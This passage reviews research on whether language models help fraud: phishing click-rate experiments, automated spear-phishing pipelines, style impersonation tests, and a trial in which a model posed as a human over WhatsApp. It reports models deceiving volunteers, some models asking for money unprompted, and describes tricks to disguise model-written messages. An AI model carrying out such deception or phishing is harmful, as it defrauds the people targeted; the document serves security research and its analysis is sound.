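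Whether the model or the human teams do better can depend on how much training the recipients have had. In November 2024, Hoxhunt's agent did better than the human teams against beginners, but much worse against people with more than six months of training. This pattern is hard to interpret, because people with long training may differ from beginners in other ways. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a study of how to interpret data from phishing simulations, warns that who gets training often depends on who clicked before, so a simple comparison can confuse the effect of training with a lasting difference between people.

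The sending address may matter more than anything in the text. Bethany and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data on the fake page, and 34 replied. They rated how far they agreed that the internal address had influenced their trust in the email, and the average was 4.77, where 5 meant strong agreement. The average for urgency was only 3.43. So few volunteers may not represent the rest, but their answers fit the click rates. The supervisor's email drew 4.6 times as many clicks as the stranger's job offer, while whether GPT-4 or the professional wrote the email made almost no difference in either case.

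### What better writing is worth

Replacing a competent human writer with a model seems to change the click rate only slightly when the topic and the sender stay the same. Bethany and colleagues' results are compatible with anything from no advantage for GPT-4 to an advantage of about 2.5 percentage points. The upper end would mean over a fifth more clicks for the same effort, but a better pretext or a more trusted sender has a far larger effect.

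Part of the reason is that mass phishing never needed much writing. Heiding and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs 15 minutes to find or write a generic email and 5 minutes to produce one with a model. At their assumed rate of $100 an hour, the model saves the attacker about $17, or less than a fifth of a cent per recipient if the email goes to 10,000 people. Criminals can also copy emails that have worked before, as Heiding and colleagues did for their first group. Bethany and colleagues cite an analysis by Ho and colleagues of 113 million emails from 92 organisations, in which most lateral phishers used generic text and still took over additional accounts.

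None of these experiments compared a model's emails with those written by someone who writes the victims' language badly, so they don't show how much a model would help such a person. The closest evidence is the Harvard comparison between GPT-4 and the copied scam, which was too small to be conclusive.

Models might also help emails get past spam filters, which most of these tests bypassed. At the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, about 5% of phishing attacks got past the automatic defences. If rewording raised that share to 10%, twice as many people would see the emails, a much larger gain than GPT-4's prose produced. Bethany and colleagues mention research on using models to reword phishing emails to get past filters, but their experiment did not test this.

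Newer models may write more persuasive emails than those in these studies, most of which date from 2023 and 2024. Models had already improved by then. Bethany and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which emails by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, deceived fewer people than human-written ones. GPT-4, in contrast, matched a professional. Further gains are possible, but a generic email has to suit thousands of strangers at once, so even a very good writer can't mention the conference one recipient attended last week or the invoice another is waiting for.

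## Does automatic personalisation make phishing more effective?

Spear phishing can use those details, and there is good reason to expect this to work. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which using information about victims' social connections raised the success rate from 16% to 72%. Czybik and colleagues cite the security company Barracuda Networks, which linked spear phishing to 66% of data breaches, although spear phishing made up only 0.1% of phishing emails. The Barracuda figure is weaker evidence that personal details make phishing more effective, since criminals presumably save their most laborious emails for the most valuable victims.

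A language model could do that work. Czybik and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which a researcher named Hazell had models use text from Wikipedia to write tailored emails to more than 600 members of the UK Parliament. The test showed that a model can personalise emails cheaply, but Hazell never sent them, so it did not show whether they would deceive anyone.

### A test on 7,741 university employees

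Czybik and colleagues ran the largest test, at TU Braunschweig, a German university. Their program needs only a person's email address. It enters the address into a search engine and downloads the first five pages. One language model extracts information about the address's owner, and another combines the extracts into a profile. A third model picks the most suitable of 12 invented senders, such as a conference organiser, and a retrained copy of that model writes the email. All the models were open-weight and small enough to run on a single graphics card. Each email cost about three cents.

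The search found information about 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. The team randomly chose 100 of these to receive spear phishing emails written by hand and 600 to receive generic emails. The program wrote the emails for the other 3,310. The search found nothing about the remaining 3,731 employees, so they could only get a generic email.

A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the 100 emails. The researcher had the same information and list of senders as the program, and spent five minutes reading and two minutes writing for each person. The team also used two generic messages. One, written by a human, asked staff to reset their password for the university's file-sharing service. The other, the best of three drafts by GPT-4o, invited them to a survey about communication within the university.

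A week before the first emails went out, all staff received a notice that a phishing exercise was coming and that they should delete anything suspicious. The emails bypassed the university's spam filter, but this probably made little difference, because when the filter did examine 3,949 emails from the team, it flagged only one.

The team reports click rates of 10.0% for the program's emails, 24.2% for the handwritten spear phishing emails, 3.7% for the model's generic email and 4.1% for the human-written generic email. It concludes that automatic personalisation "almost triples" the click rate.

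### How large the gain was

The 10.0% is a share of emails sent, while the other three rates are shares of emails delivered. The program's click rate was 10.4% of delivered emails, so the inconsistency makes the program look slightly worse than it was. The team also gives an exact multiplier of 2.74, which matches its counts only if the personalised side includes the handwritten emails. Without them, the multiplier is 2.6.

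Who received the generic emails matters much more. About 85% of those delivered went to people the search had found nothing about, and these people seem to click less in general. The survey invitation drew clicks from 3.2% of them, compared with 6.8% of the people with profiles. Some of them may hardly use their university address, since only 79% of the survey invitations sent to them arrived, compared with 88% of those sent to people with profiles.

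The fair comparison is therefore among people with profiles, whom the team assigned to the different emails at random.

| Email | Delivered to people with profiles | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by the program | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by a model | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, by people | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |

These counts imply that the program's emails drew about 1.5 times as many clicks as the model's generic email and 2.1 times as many as the human-written one. Both ratios are uncertain because the generic groups are small. The ratio of 1.5 could plausibly be anywhere from no gain to 2.4, and chance would produce a gap this large about one time in sixteen. Pooling the two generic emails gives a ratio of 1.8, with a range from 1.2 to 2.5, and that gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The program's emails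 did better than the generic ones, but they probably drew closer to double the clicks than triple.

Some of that gain may have come from the topic and the sender, which also differed. The program mostly posed as an outside academic inviting staff to a conference, a seminar or a joint project. The generic emails were a survey and a password reset, and staff had already practised on password resets in two 2024 exercises, with click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. A well-chosen academic invitation without any personal details might have beaten both generic emails. Testing this would have required sending the same invitation with and without the details, which the experiment did not do.

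### Personal details or a better pretext?

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) used an email similar to that invitation in a smaller experiment, described in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. They recruited 101 volunteers, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers stated their university and field of work. The researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails, then randomly divided them into four groups.

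The control group received an email adapted from a scam in a researcher's own inbox, advertising a research workshop with a fee. For the fully automated group, GPT-4o searched the web for each participant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email about that person's projects, interests or colleagues. Another group received emails made the same way, but the researchers could correct them before sending. The last group received an email written by human experts, in which a supposed researcher at a top university offered a limited number of places on a multidisciplinary project. Only the recipient's name differed between these emails.

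The click rates were 12% for the control email (3 of 26 people), 54% for the fully automated emails (14 of 26), 56% for the corrected ones (14 of 25) and 54% for the experts' email (13 of 24).

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the automated emails performed on par with human experts, so the experts' one shared email did as well as 26 emails that a model had tailored to individual recipients. The control email and the experts' email both contained very little about the recipient, yet their click rates differed by 42 percentage points. A better pretext can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the control email and the automated ones. The experiment can't show how much of the automated emails' success came from personal details and how much from an attractive offer.

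The participants' explanations suggest the details contributed. Among those who explained their reaction, about 40% in the two AI groups mentioned personalisation as a reason to trust the email, compared with about 20% in the experts' group and none in the control group. But people are not always right about why they clicked, and the researchers sorted the answers together without checking whether independent readers would sort them the same way.

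The researchers also argue that the experts' email worked only because everyone in the group was connected to a university. Nurses, builders and accountants have no project in common, so a single email would suit few of them, whereas a program can find something different for each person. This is plausible, and it may be the main advantage of automatic personalisation, but neither experiment tested it because both studied people at universities.

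Human corrections made no visible difference, with 14 clicks in each AI group. With so few people, only a very large benefit would have shown up. The researchers edited the text of 48% of the emails in the corrected group, usually by changing a word or two, and fixed the search results for 8%.

### Why the two experiments disagree about human writers

In Braunschweig, the human expert's emails drew more than twice as many clicks as the program's, while in the smaller experiment the model and the experts did equally well. Chance could explain part of the difference between the two experiments, since 14 clicks among 26 people is compatible with a true click rate from about 35% to 71%. A model that was about 40% worse than the experts, or about 67% better, could have produced the same result. But the Braunschweig counts suggest that the program was between 38% and 70% worse than the human expert.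 These ranges barely overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The human expert in Braunschweig wrote a separate email to each of 100 people, while the human experts in the smaller experiment wrote one for the whole group. Heiding and colleagues class the AI's emails as "hyper-personalized" and the experts' as "semi-personalized". Their AI therefore matched a good shared email, which is a lower standard than an email an expert writes for one person.

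A formatting error may also have raised the experts' click rate. In 11 of their 24 emails, it turned most of the text after the intended link into one large link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who got the email as planned. If the error helped, perhaps because a large link is easier to notice or to click by mistake, the experts' rate without it may have been nearer 38%. The difference could also be due to chance.

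The models also differed. The Braunschweig program wrote its emails with a version of Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the strongest models available in 2024. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles than their own models had. They treat their click rate as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, which is reasonable for these recipients because criminals can now use much stronger models. They also describe the handwritten emails as an upper bound on what better models might achieve, but an email that one person wrote in two minutes is not the best possible email.

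Heiding and colleagues' search tool also started with more information than the Braunschweig program, which had only an address. Heiding's tool had each volunteer's university and field, which helped it tell apart people with the same name. The researchers judged 88% of its profiles accurate and sufficient, and only 4% described the wrong person.

Finally, the Braunschweig staff knew that fake emails were coming, while the volunteers in the other experiment were expecting offers that matched their interests. This probably explains much of the gap in click rates for the human-written emails, which were 54% among the volunteers and 24% among the staff. It explains less well why the model's emails did worse than the human-written ones in Braunschweig, unless wary readers are better at noticing a small model's mistakes. Real victims have neither been warned a week earlier nor signed up for tailored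 offers, so neither experiment's click rates are a good forecast for an actual attack.

### The source of the 54% figure

The smaller experiment has had much more influence than its size justifies. Microsoft, in an overview of current threats, gives click-through rates of 54% for "AI-automated phishing emails" and 12% for "standard attempts", and calls this a 4.5-fold increase. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*, which covers Microsoft's Digital Defense Report 2025, repeats both rates and adds that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

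All three figures match the first version of the 101-person study, released as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). Microsoft very likely took them from there. Its overview prints the 54% click rate next to a figure based on 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts, so a reader could easily assume that Microsoft had observed that rate across its own customers.

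If the inference is right, the 54% represents 14 people and the 12% represents 3. The difference is too large to be chance, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. The counts are compatible with anything from 1.5 to 14 times as many clicks. The term "standard attempts" also overstates the comparison, which was one email about a workshop.

The control email was better than a standard scam email at getting past filters. During trial runs, mail providers blocked some of the scam emails that the researchers considered for the control group, so the researchers dropped those and toned down the text until it got through. The filters blocked none of the AI's emails. Ordinary scams would probably have done worse than 12% as a share of all emails sent, and the AI's advantage would have been larger. But the experts' shared email reached 54% without a model, so a skilled fraudster's gain from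 using one could still be close to zero.

### Why longer profiles drew fewer clicks

In Braunschweig, more information about a target did not make the program's emails more effective, though one would expect it to. Czybik and colleagues divided the people with profiles into three groups of about equal size by profile length. The program's emails drew clicks from 12.7% of those with short profiles, 12.1% of those with medium ones and 6.3% of those with long ones. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

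Among people with long profiles, the two generic emails together drew 5.5%, so the program's personalisation added almost nothing. In the other two groups combined, the program's emails drew 12.4%, about twice the 6.0% for the generic ones.

The team attributes the drop to how its models handled the material. When the search found little, the program repeated the few facts it had, and the email stayed close to them. When the search found a lot, the models paraphrased and went off topic, which made the email vaguer. To test this, the team compared the words in the search extracts with those in the profile on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical overlap was about 0.4 for short profiles, 0.28 for medium ones and 0.2 for long ones. The team also measured the share of the profile's words that reappeared in the email, which was 17% for long profiles and 18% for the others.

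These measurements support the explanation only weakly. The overlap fell most between short and medium profiles, where the click rate hardly changed. And a difference of one percentage point in reused words seems far too small to halve the number of clicks.

Mistakes in personal details may matter more than vagueness. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. In a third of their comments about personal details, participants gave those details as a reason for suspicion. One email told a recipient who never writes lesson plans to bring them, and another mentioned an events team that did not exist. A long profile gives a model more opportunities for such errors, and the Braunschweig models sometimes mixed up people with similar names. The Braunschweig team measured the length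 of a text that a model had written, and a longer text need not contain more true facts.

An email also seems able to use only a few facts about its target. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues gave models the recent posts of 200 public Instagram accounts and had them write almost 18,000 phishing emails. The emails typically contained 17 to 50 names of people, places, organisations and the like, but only one or two details came from the target's posts. The models had invented most of the rest. Posts after about the tenth also added little new information. If an email needs only one or two true details, a fraudster gains little from collecting many more.

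The people may differ too. Those with long profiles probably include many professors, who receive so many invitations from unknown conferences that they may ignore them all. They did not seem more careful in general, since people with short and long profiles clicked on the generic emails at the same rate, 5.5%. But each rate comes from only 183 people, and neither generic email was a conference invitation. The team could have separated the explanations by choosing some of the long profiles at random and cutting them down to a few facts. If those recipients had then clicked more often, the cause would have been the program rather than the audience.

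BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the study's researchers work, recommends that people and organisations reduce the personal information that others can link to them online. This makes sense for someone whose email address appears nowhere else, because a search would find nothing to personalise an email with. But the results give no reason to think that trimming a long public record to a short one would help, because people with short profiles clicked most. People with long profiles aren't safe either. If too much material made their emails less effective, a criminal could tell the model to choose two facts and ignore the rest.

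### Emails that look convincing

Other researchers have asked people to judge phishing emails instead of trying to deceive them. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, participants entered information about their work, and GPT-4o used this information to write eight emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was, from 0 to 100, and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

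| Information given to the model | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Participants said they would open the link in nearly a third of their answers at the lowest level of personalisation, although they had been told that the emails were fake, so these answers can't be treated as click rates. The differences between levels are more informative, because the same people judged all four under the same conditions. Only the highest level differed clearly from the lowest in intention to click. The mention of a coworker and a project may not explain all of that difference, because GPT-4o wrote each email from scratch and the sender, tone and request varied along with the personal details.

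Among survey answers other than opening the link, reporting the email fell from 37% at the lowest level to 28% at the highest, while simply deleting it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave this way at work, personalised phishing has an advantage that click rates don't measure. Recipients are less likely to report it, and a single report can lead a firm to warn everyone else.

The study by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues is further removed from real behaviour, because participants judged emails meant for someone else. The 70 participants saw screenshots of phishing emails mixed with ordinary business messages. Half saw phishing emails that models had written from Instagram posts, and the other half saw real phishing emails from an industry archive. On a suspiciousness scale from 1 to 5, the models' emails scored 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. Participants who saw the models' emails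 rated the ordinary business messages 3.11, so they found the phishing emails, if anything, less suspicious than genuine mail.

The gap is large, but it probably exaggerates how well the emails would work. The target would immediately notice that the model had invented a friend or a concert, but a stranger can't tell. Francia and colleagues' participants rejected emails for this reason when they mentioned lesson plans or a team that did not exist. The comparison with real phishing is also uneven, because the archive collects emails that someone has recognised and reported, so the most convincing real attacks are the least likely to be in it.

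The most effective emails in Francia and colleagues' survey used information that a search engine seldom finds. Participants said they would open the link in 47% of the emails in which a named sender mentioned their real coworker, compared with 31% of those from a department or organisation. The participants had supplied the coworker's name and the shared project themselves. A fraudster would usually need access to someone's mailbox to learn these details, and would also find hundreds of examples there of how that person writes.

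## Can a model imitate one person's writing?

A language model can use examples of a person's writing to write new messages in a similar style. Some researchers test these imitations with authorship verification, a statistical test of whether two texts have the same author, and others show them to people who know the writer. Imitations usually fail the statistical test, but people accept many of them, even when they know the writer well.

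### How software compares two texts

Verification software typically turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and measures the angle between the two vectors. A common measure is cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Here u and v are the vectors, |u| and |v| are their lengths, and u · v is what you get by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. Vectors that point in the same direction have a distance of 0, and vectors at right angles have a distance of 1.

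Suppose the software counted only dashes and exclamation marks. An email with four dashes and three exclamation marks becomes (4, 3), and one with three dashes and four exclamation marks becomes (3, 4). Both vectors have a length of 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. An email with no dashes and five exclamation marks, (0, 5), is 0.40 away from the first. Real systems use hundreds of numbers, which a neural network learns to assign so that texts by the same person end up close together. A single number rarely represents anything as simple as a count of dashes.

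Interpreting the distance between two texts requires knowing how far apart genuine texts are. Gupta and Ishihara (2026) measured this in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, using Amazon product reviews of about 700 words each. They compared 2,144 pairs of reviews by the same person with 2,144 pairs by different people, and repeated the comparison ten times. The average distance was 0.197 for the same author and 0.371 for different authors. The threshold that best separated the two kinds of pair was 0.265, so two reviews closer than that count as the work of one author.

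The two groups overlap because some people write differently from one review to the next and some strangers write alike. If the distances follow bell curves, roughly one pair in ten falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

### Six models and a hundred reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara then chose 100 people whose reviews were especially consistent. They gave each of six models three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a review of a kind of product the samples did not cover. In a simple prompt, they told the model to learn the style and write. In a detailed prompt, they told it to match the sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone, and not to copy sentences or phrases. Each model wrote 400 reviews. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the samples was below 0.265.

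| Model | Average distance, simple prompt | Average distance, detailed prompt | Success, simple prompt | Success, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.305 | 0.296 | 29% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.385 | 0.370 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.448 | 0.450 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.466 | 0.451 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.487 | 0.480 | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.447 | 0.532 | 3% | 0% |

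Claude's reviews were about as far from the samples as a typical stranger's would be, and the bottom four models' reviews were even further away. This is probably because each model has its own writing habits. Software trained on word frequencies correctly classified 87% of reviews as written by a person or by a specific one of the six models.

Gemini 3 Pro passed about a third of the time, but largely by copying. Its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples with the simple prompt and 690 with the detailed prompt, which forbade copying, or three or four per review. When the researchers split each person's six genuine reviews into two sets of three, they found only 58 identical sentences between the sets across all 100 people. Gemini also copied other sentences with small changes. One reviewer had written that convincing Fitbit to add a feature was the hard part, and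 Gemini reused the sentence with "the developers" in place of "fitbit".

Gupta and Ishihara conclude that a low distance does not prove that a model has imitated someone's style, and that researchers should also check for copied text. Rescoring Gemini's reviews without the copied sentences would show how much of its success depended on them.

The choice of reviewers probably made all the models look better than they would with ordinary people. For five of the six models, people who wrote consistently were clearly easier to imitate, whereas an unusual style made no reliable difference. The threshold was also lenient for these reviewers, because their own reviews were only 0.131 apart on average and an imitation could be twice that far away and still pass. But the researchers ran their tests in December 2025 and January 2026, and newer models may do better.

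### Why tests on emails disagree

How well a model imitates someone's writing depends a lot on the kind of text. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave six models five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked them to write that text in the person's style. Verification software then compared the result with the original. It attributed both texts to the same author about 96% of the time for emails by employees of the energy company Enron, 95% to 97% for news articles, 50% to 66% for forum posts and 17% to 21% for blogs. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can partly imitate people in structured writing but struggle with informal writing.

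Emails that the models wrote without seeing any samples still passed about 85% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence of imitation. The summary may explain much of this, because it gave the imitation the same content as the original, and software can attribute two texts to the same author because they cover the same subject.

For a more informative measure in the study, Wang and colleagues used different software to pick which five of 150 employees were most likely to have written each email. The right person was among the five for about 60% of the emails written with samples and 28% of those written without. Samples helped, but increasing the number from two to ten made little difference.

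Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, also used Enron emails and came to a less alarming conclusion. They had GPT-4o rewrite the same email in each target's style, so the imitation had no particular topic in common with the target's own emails. They did the same with text messages and tweets. Six verification methods then scored the imitations, with positive scores favouring the same author and negative scores different authors. For three of the methods, they also masked words that carry the topic.

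A large majority of the scores were negative. Scores for tweets were the most negative, and scores for emails were closest to zero, which means the results for emails were the least certain. This fits the pattern Wang and colleagues found, although the success rates are very different. Elaborate prompts did not help. GPT-4o did about as well with a one-sentence request as it did when it drafted several plans and several texts and picked the best.

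Some of the methods were better at rejecting GPT-4o's imitations than at rejecting genuine texts by other people. Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's wording was more varied than that of the people it imitated, which probably explains the difference. People repeat favourite phrases, and a text without that repetition stands out. Gupta and Ishihara similarly found that every model except Gemini generally reused the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers did. The software may therefore be detecting machine-written text as much as the wrong author.

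All three studies relied on prompts and a modest number of samples, so they don't show what a determined attacker could achieve. Gupta and Ishihara cite *Masks and Mimicry* (2025), in which Alperin and colleagues used more deliberate methods with open-weight models. In their best result, imitations got past verification software in 78% of cases, so a typical attempt presumably did worse.

### What people who know the writer notice

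For fraud, what matters is whether the recipient notices anything wrong. A bookkeeper doesn't run verification software on her mail, and the software would have little text to analyze if she did, because a note about new bank details may be only sixty words long.

An imitation can fail expert analysis and still deceive its intended readers. Zeng and Nini recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie on a cruise around the world and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He wrote the emails without a language model, copying her frequent use of semicolons. They fooled some recipients for a time, though forensic linguists later showed that he and Debbie used semicolons in grammatically different ways.

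The test closest to business email is small. Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (*Panza*, 2024) retrained a small open-weight model on the emails of each of five writers. A person who knew the writer was warned that a computer had written some of a set of 20 emails, then read them and marked each as credible or suspicious.

Readers found 24% of the genuine emails suspicious. They suspected 28% of the emails from a model retrained on most of the writer's mail, 32% of those from a model retrained on only 75 emails, and 64% of those from the same model without retraining. Each figure represents 25 emails, so readers suspected only one or two more of each retrained model's emails than of the genuine ones. With so few emails, the test could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. Results also varied widely between writers, with all five of the more fully trained model's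 imitations of one writer drawing suspicion, but none of its imitations of two others.

In live chats, people distinguished models from the real person more easily. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people chatted for three minutes at a time with someone they knew or with a model imitating that person, then said whether they had been talking to a human. They judged the real person to be human 71% of the time, the best retrained model 44% and the best prompt-only model 25%. The prompted models tended to be too polished and too enthusiastic. A small model retrained on 500 examples did as well as the best prompted one, and the researchers estimated the computing cost of their approach at less than $5. The failures in the prompt-only studies may therefore reflect the limits of prompting more than the limits of what models can do with a person's writing.

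Reading someone's messages regularly seems to protect people better than being close to them. Shi and colleagues found that the models could fool even the imitated person's friends and siblings if they rarely texted that person. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked seven acquaintances and five strangers to rank replies from one volunteer and from five versions of a small model imitating the volunteer. The acquaintances put the real reply first most often. The strangers, who had seen only a short profile, more often preferred a reply from a model. The study covers only one imitated person, but the result makes sense because strangers don't remember the person's style. A bookkeeper who gets one email a month from a supplier's salesman is probably more like the strangers than the acquaintances.

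To measure uplift, researchers also need to know how well a human imitator would do. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) included that baseline. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to imitate the paper's lead author, drawing on about 434,000 messages from a decade of his conversations. His friends chatted with two players for up to ten minutes and had to say which one was him. They chose him over the model in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the players were the model and a friend imitating him, and they chose the model seven times.

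Chance could easily produce either result, so the study doesn't show whether the model was better than the friends or worse than the man himself. Human imitators were hard to spot too. In separate games without a model, players picked the right person in only 17 of 30 rounds, which is also consistent with guessing.

Friends who noticed something odd about the model often mentioned exaggeration, such as too many emojis. One player saw "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. The model also missed shared memories. The real man mentioned New Orleans in a way that reminded a friend of a bachelor party there, while the model failed to respond when the city came up. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, questions about recent events or where the person was at the time consistently exposed the models. A model with web search could now answer questions about the news, but it would still have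 to invent the person's location.

Participants in all these experiments knew that they were judging who had written something. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that people normally assume a message comes from its apparent sender, so an employee reading her email would probably notice less. But she might read a request to redirect a large payment more carefully, because more is at stake than in their game, where players discussed problems such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

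### What a stolen mailbox adds

Gemini's copying was a failure to imitate style, but a fraudster has no reason to avoid copying. If he has access to a supplier's mailbox, he can reuse last month's invoice email and change only the account number, much as the intruders at Unatrac reused stolen templates. A model offers almost no uplift on that first message to someone who can read the mailbox and knows the language.

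A model becomes more useful when no old email fits the situation, such as when the bookkeeper asks why the account has changed. The reply needs the right style and the right facts. Guo and colleagues found that retraining helped a model mainly with everyday tone, while looking up old messages helped it more with the person's opinions and preferences. Combining the two worked best. Shi and colleagues found that access to summaries of past conversations made a retrained model more convincing on personal topics, although it sometimes inserted details from those conversations where they didn't belong.

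In a small test by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, retraining a model on 75 emails produced fairly convincing imitations, so a mailbox often contains enough material. Their method usually takes less than an hour and can run on a single consumer graphics card. Public models may also help impersonators. Many of those that Shi and colleagues tested refused a direct instruction to ask for money, but asked for financial help without being told to when the prompt included a payment account name.

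A model probably helps most when the fraudster doesn't know the supplier's language or has broken into many mailboxes. One person can learn in an afternoon how a single salesman writes, but would need weeks to do the same for forty. Copying at that scale is risky because the bookkeeper has read the original emails, and a reused remark about a holiday or a long-finished order could make her suspicious. Someone or something still has to check each message against the earlier emails.

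Firms could use verification software to check whether incoming emails match the sender's usual style, but false alarms would be a serious problem. If the software wrongly flagged one genuine email in ten, a firm that receives 1,000 emails a day from known contacts would have to investigate about 100 of them. Fraudsters could also make their emails harder to flag by copying genuine sentences, as Gemini did.

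Nicolicioiu and colleagues instead recommend digital signatures, which use cryptography to confirm where a message came from. A signature check would expose a fraudster who writes from an address that looks like the supplier's. It would help less against a fraudster with access to the supplier's real mailbox, because the mail system may sign those messages automatically.

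## Can a model keep up a deception in conversation?

A fraudster with a stolen mailbox can copy its owner's style, but many victims have never heard from the person he is pretending to be. A romance scammer invents that person and then has to answer whatever the victim writes, day after day, without contradicting himself. Tests of single emails don't measure whether a model can do this. Researchers have studied it by interviewing people who worked in such scams, having models text and phone volunteers, and having one model try to cheat another.

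### Who does the talking in a scam compound

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, researchers interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims of "romance-baiting" between 2022 and 2025. In this scam, a scammer poses as a friend or lover and steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

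The gangs' junior workers send the opening messages, drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical, and spend weeks winning the trust of the rest. They then pass each victim to a senior colleague, who gets the money from them. The researchers used insiders' accounts and staffing data to work out the structure of one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. They found that 87% did the junior work, which is typed conversation, often with scripted lines pasted in.

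That percentage comes from a single workplace, and it is a share of the staff, not of the value of their work. If a model took over every junior conversation, the division would need about 260 fewer people, but it would still depend on the other 40 to collect the money, run the fake investment site and launder the proceeds. Insiders consistently described the final stage as too important to leave to software.

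Workers already use models in the earlier stages. The researchers began asking about AI specifically in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat so far. One worker who spoke no English preferred it to Google Translate because it could also adjust the emotional tone. That worker's baseline was therefore Google Translate rather than no English at all. Nobody reported a gang that had fully automated the trust-building, and insiders said that forced labour still cost less than running the models. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the 34 may not represent all gangs.

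### A week of texting with a model

The same researchers ran a week-long trial to test whether a model could build trust without a human worker. Over WhatsApp, 22 volunteers texted both a human and a model, without knowing that one was a model. Ten other volunteers withdrew for lack of time or interest, and their trust might have been the hardest to gain.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the messages, and additional software hid signs that a model had written them. The software broke long replies into short bursts, added typing errors, waited a few minutes before answering and went offline at night. It also summarised each day's chat so that the model could refer back to it. The researchers based each day's plan on real scammers' manuals. On the fourth day the model claimed to have a fever, to win sympathy, and on the fifth it mentioned helping a friend to improve an app.

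On the seventh day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported trusting the model more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

The deception held even when the model made bad mistakes. At times it forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself again, and volunteers readily accepted the excuse that it was forgetful. When the researchers revealed that one of their two partners had been a model, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight. Picking the odder of two partners is also easier than becoming suspicious without prompting, as a real victim has to.

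The human partners were a weak baseline. They came from the lead researcher's university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs. The researchers acknowledge that real scammers, who have months of practice and work under threat, would probably do better. The trial also did not test the arrangement the insiders described, in which a worker writes with a model's help.

The requests also differed: the human recommended a puzzle app, while the model recommended a productivity app and claimed to have worked on it. People may install an app to please a friend who helped make it, whoever that friend is. Chance is also hard to rule out with so few people. By an exact test for paired answers, ten against four is statistically significant only if all four people who complied with the human's request also complied with the model's.

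### From installing an app to sending money

The app was free, and the volunteers had good reason to think the request was safe because their partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team. A stranger who makes contact through a "wrong number" text offers no such assurance and would probably persuade fewer people.

But real scammers have advantages that the trial lacked. They choose victims who seem lonely and well-off, keep going for months, and display early profits that victims can withdraw. The trial's request for an app did resemble a real step in the scam, since victims have to start using an unfamiliar investment platform. The trial is reasonable evidence that a model can bring some people to the point where a junior worker would hand them over, but not that they would go on to pay.

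Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion with real money in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and some to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for years. A control group chatted with a model about an unrelated topic. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person.

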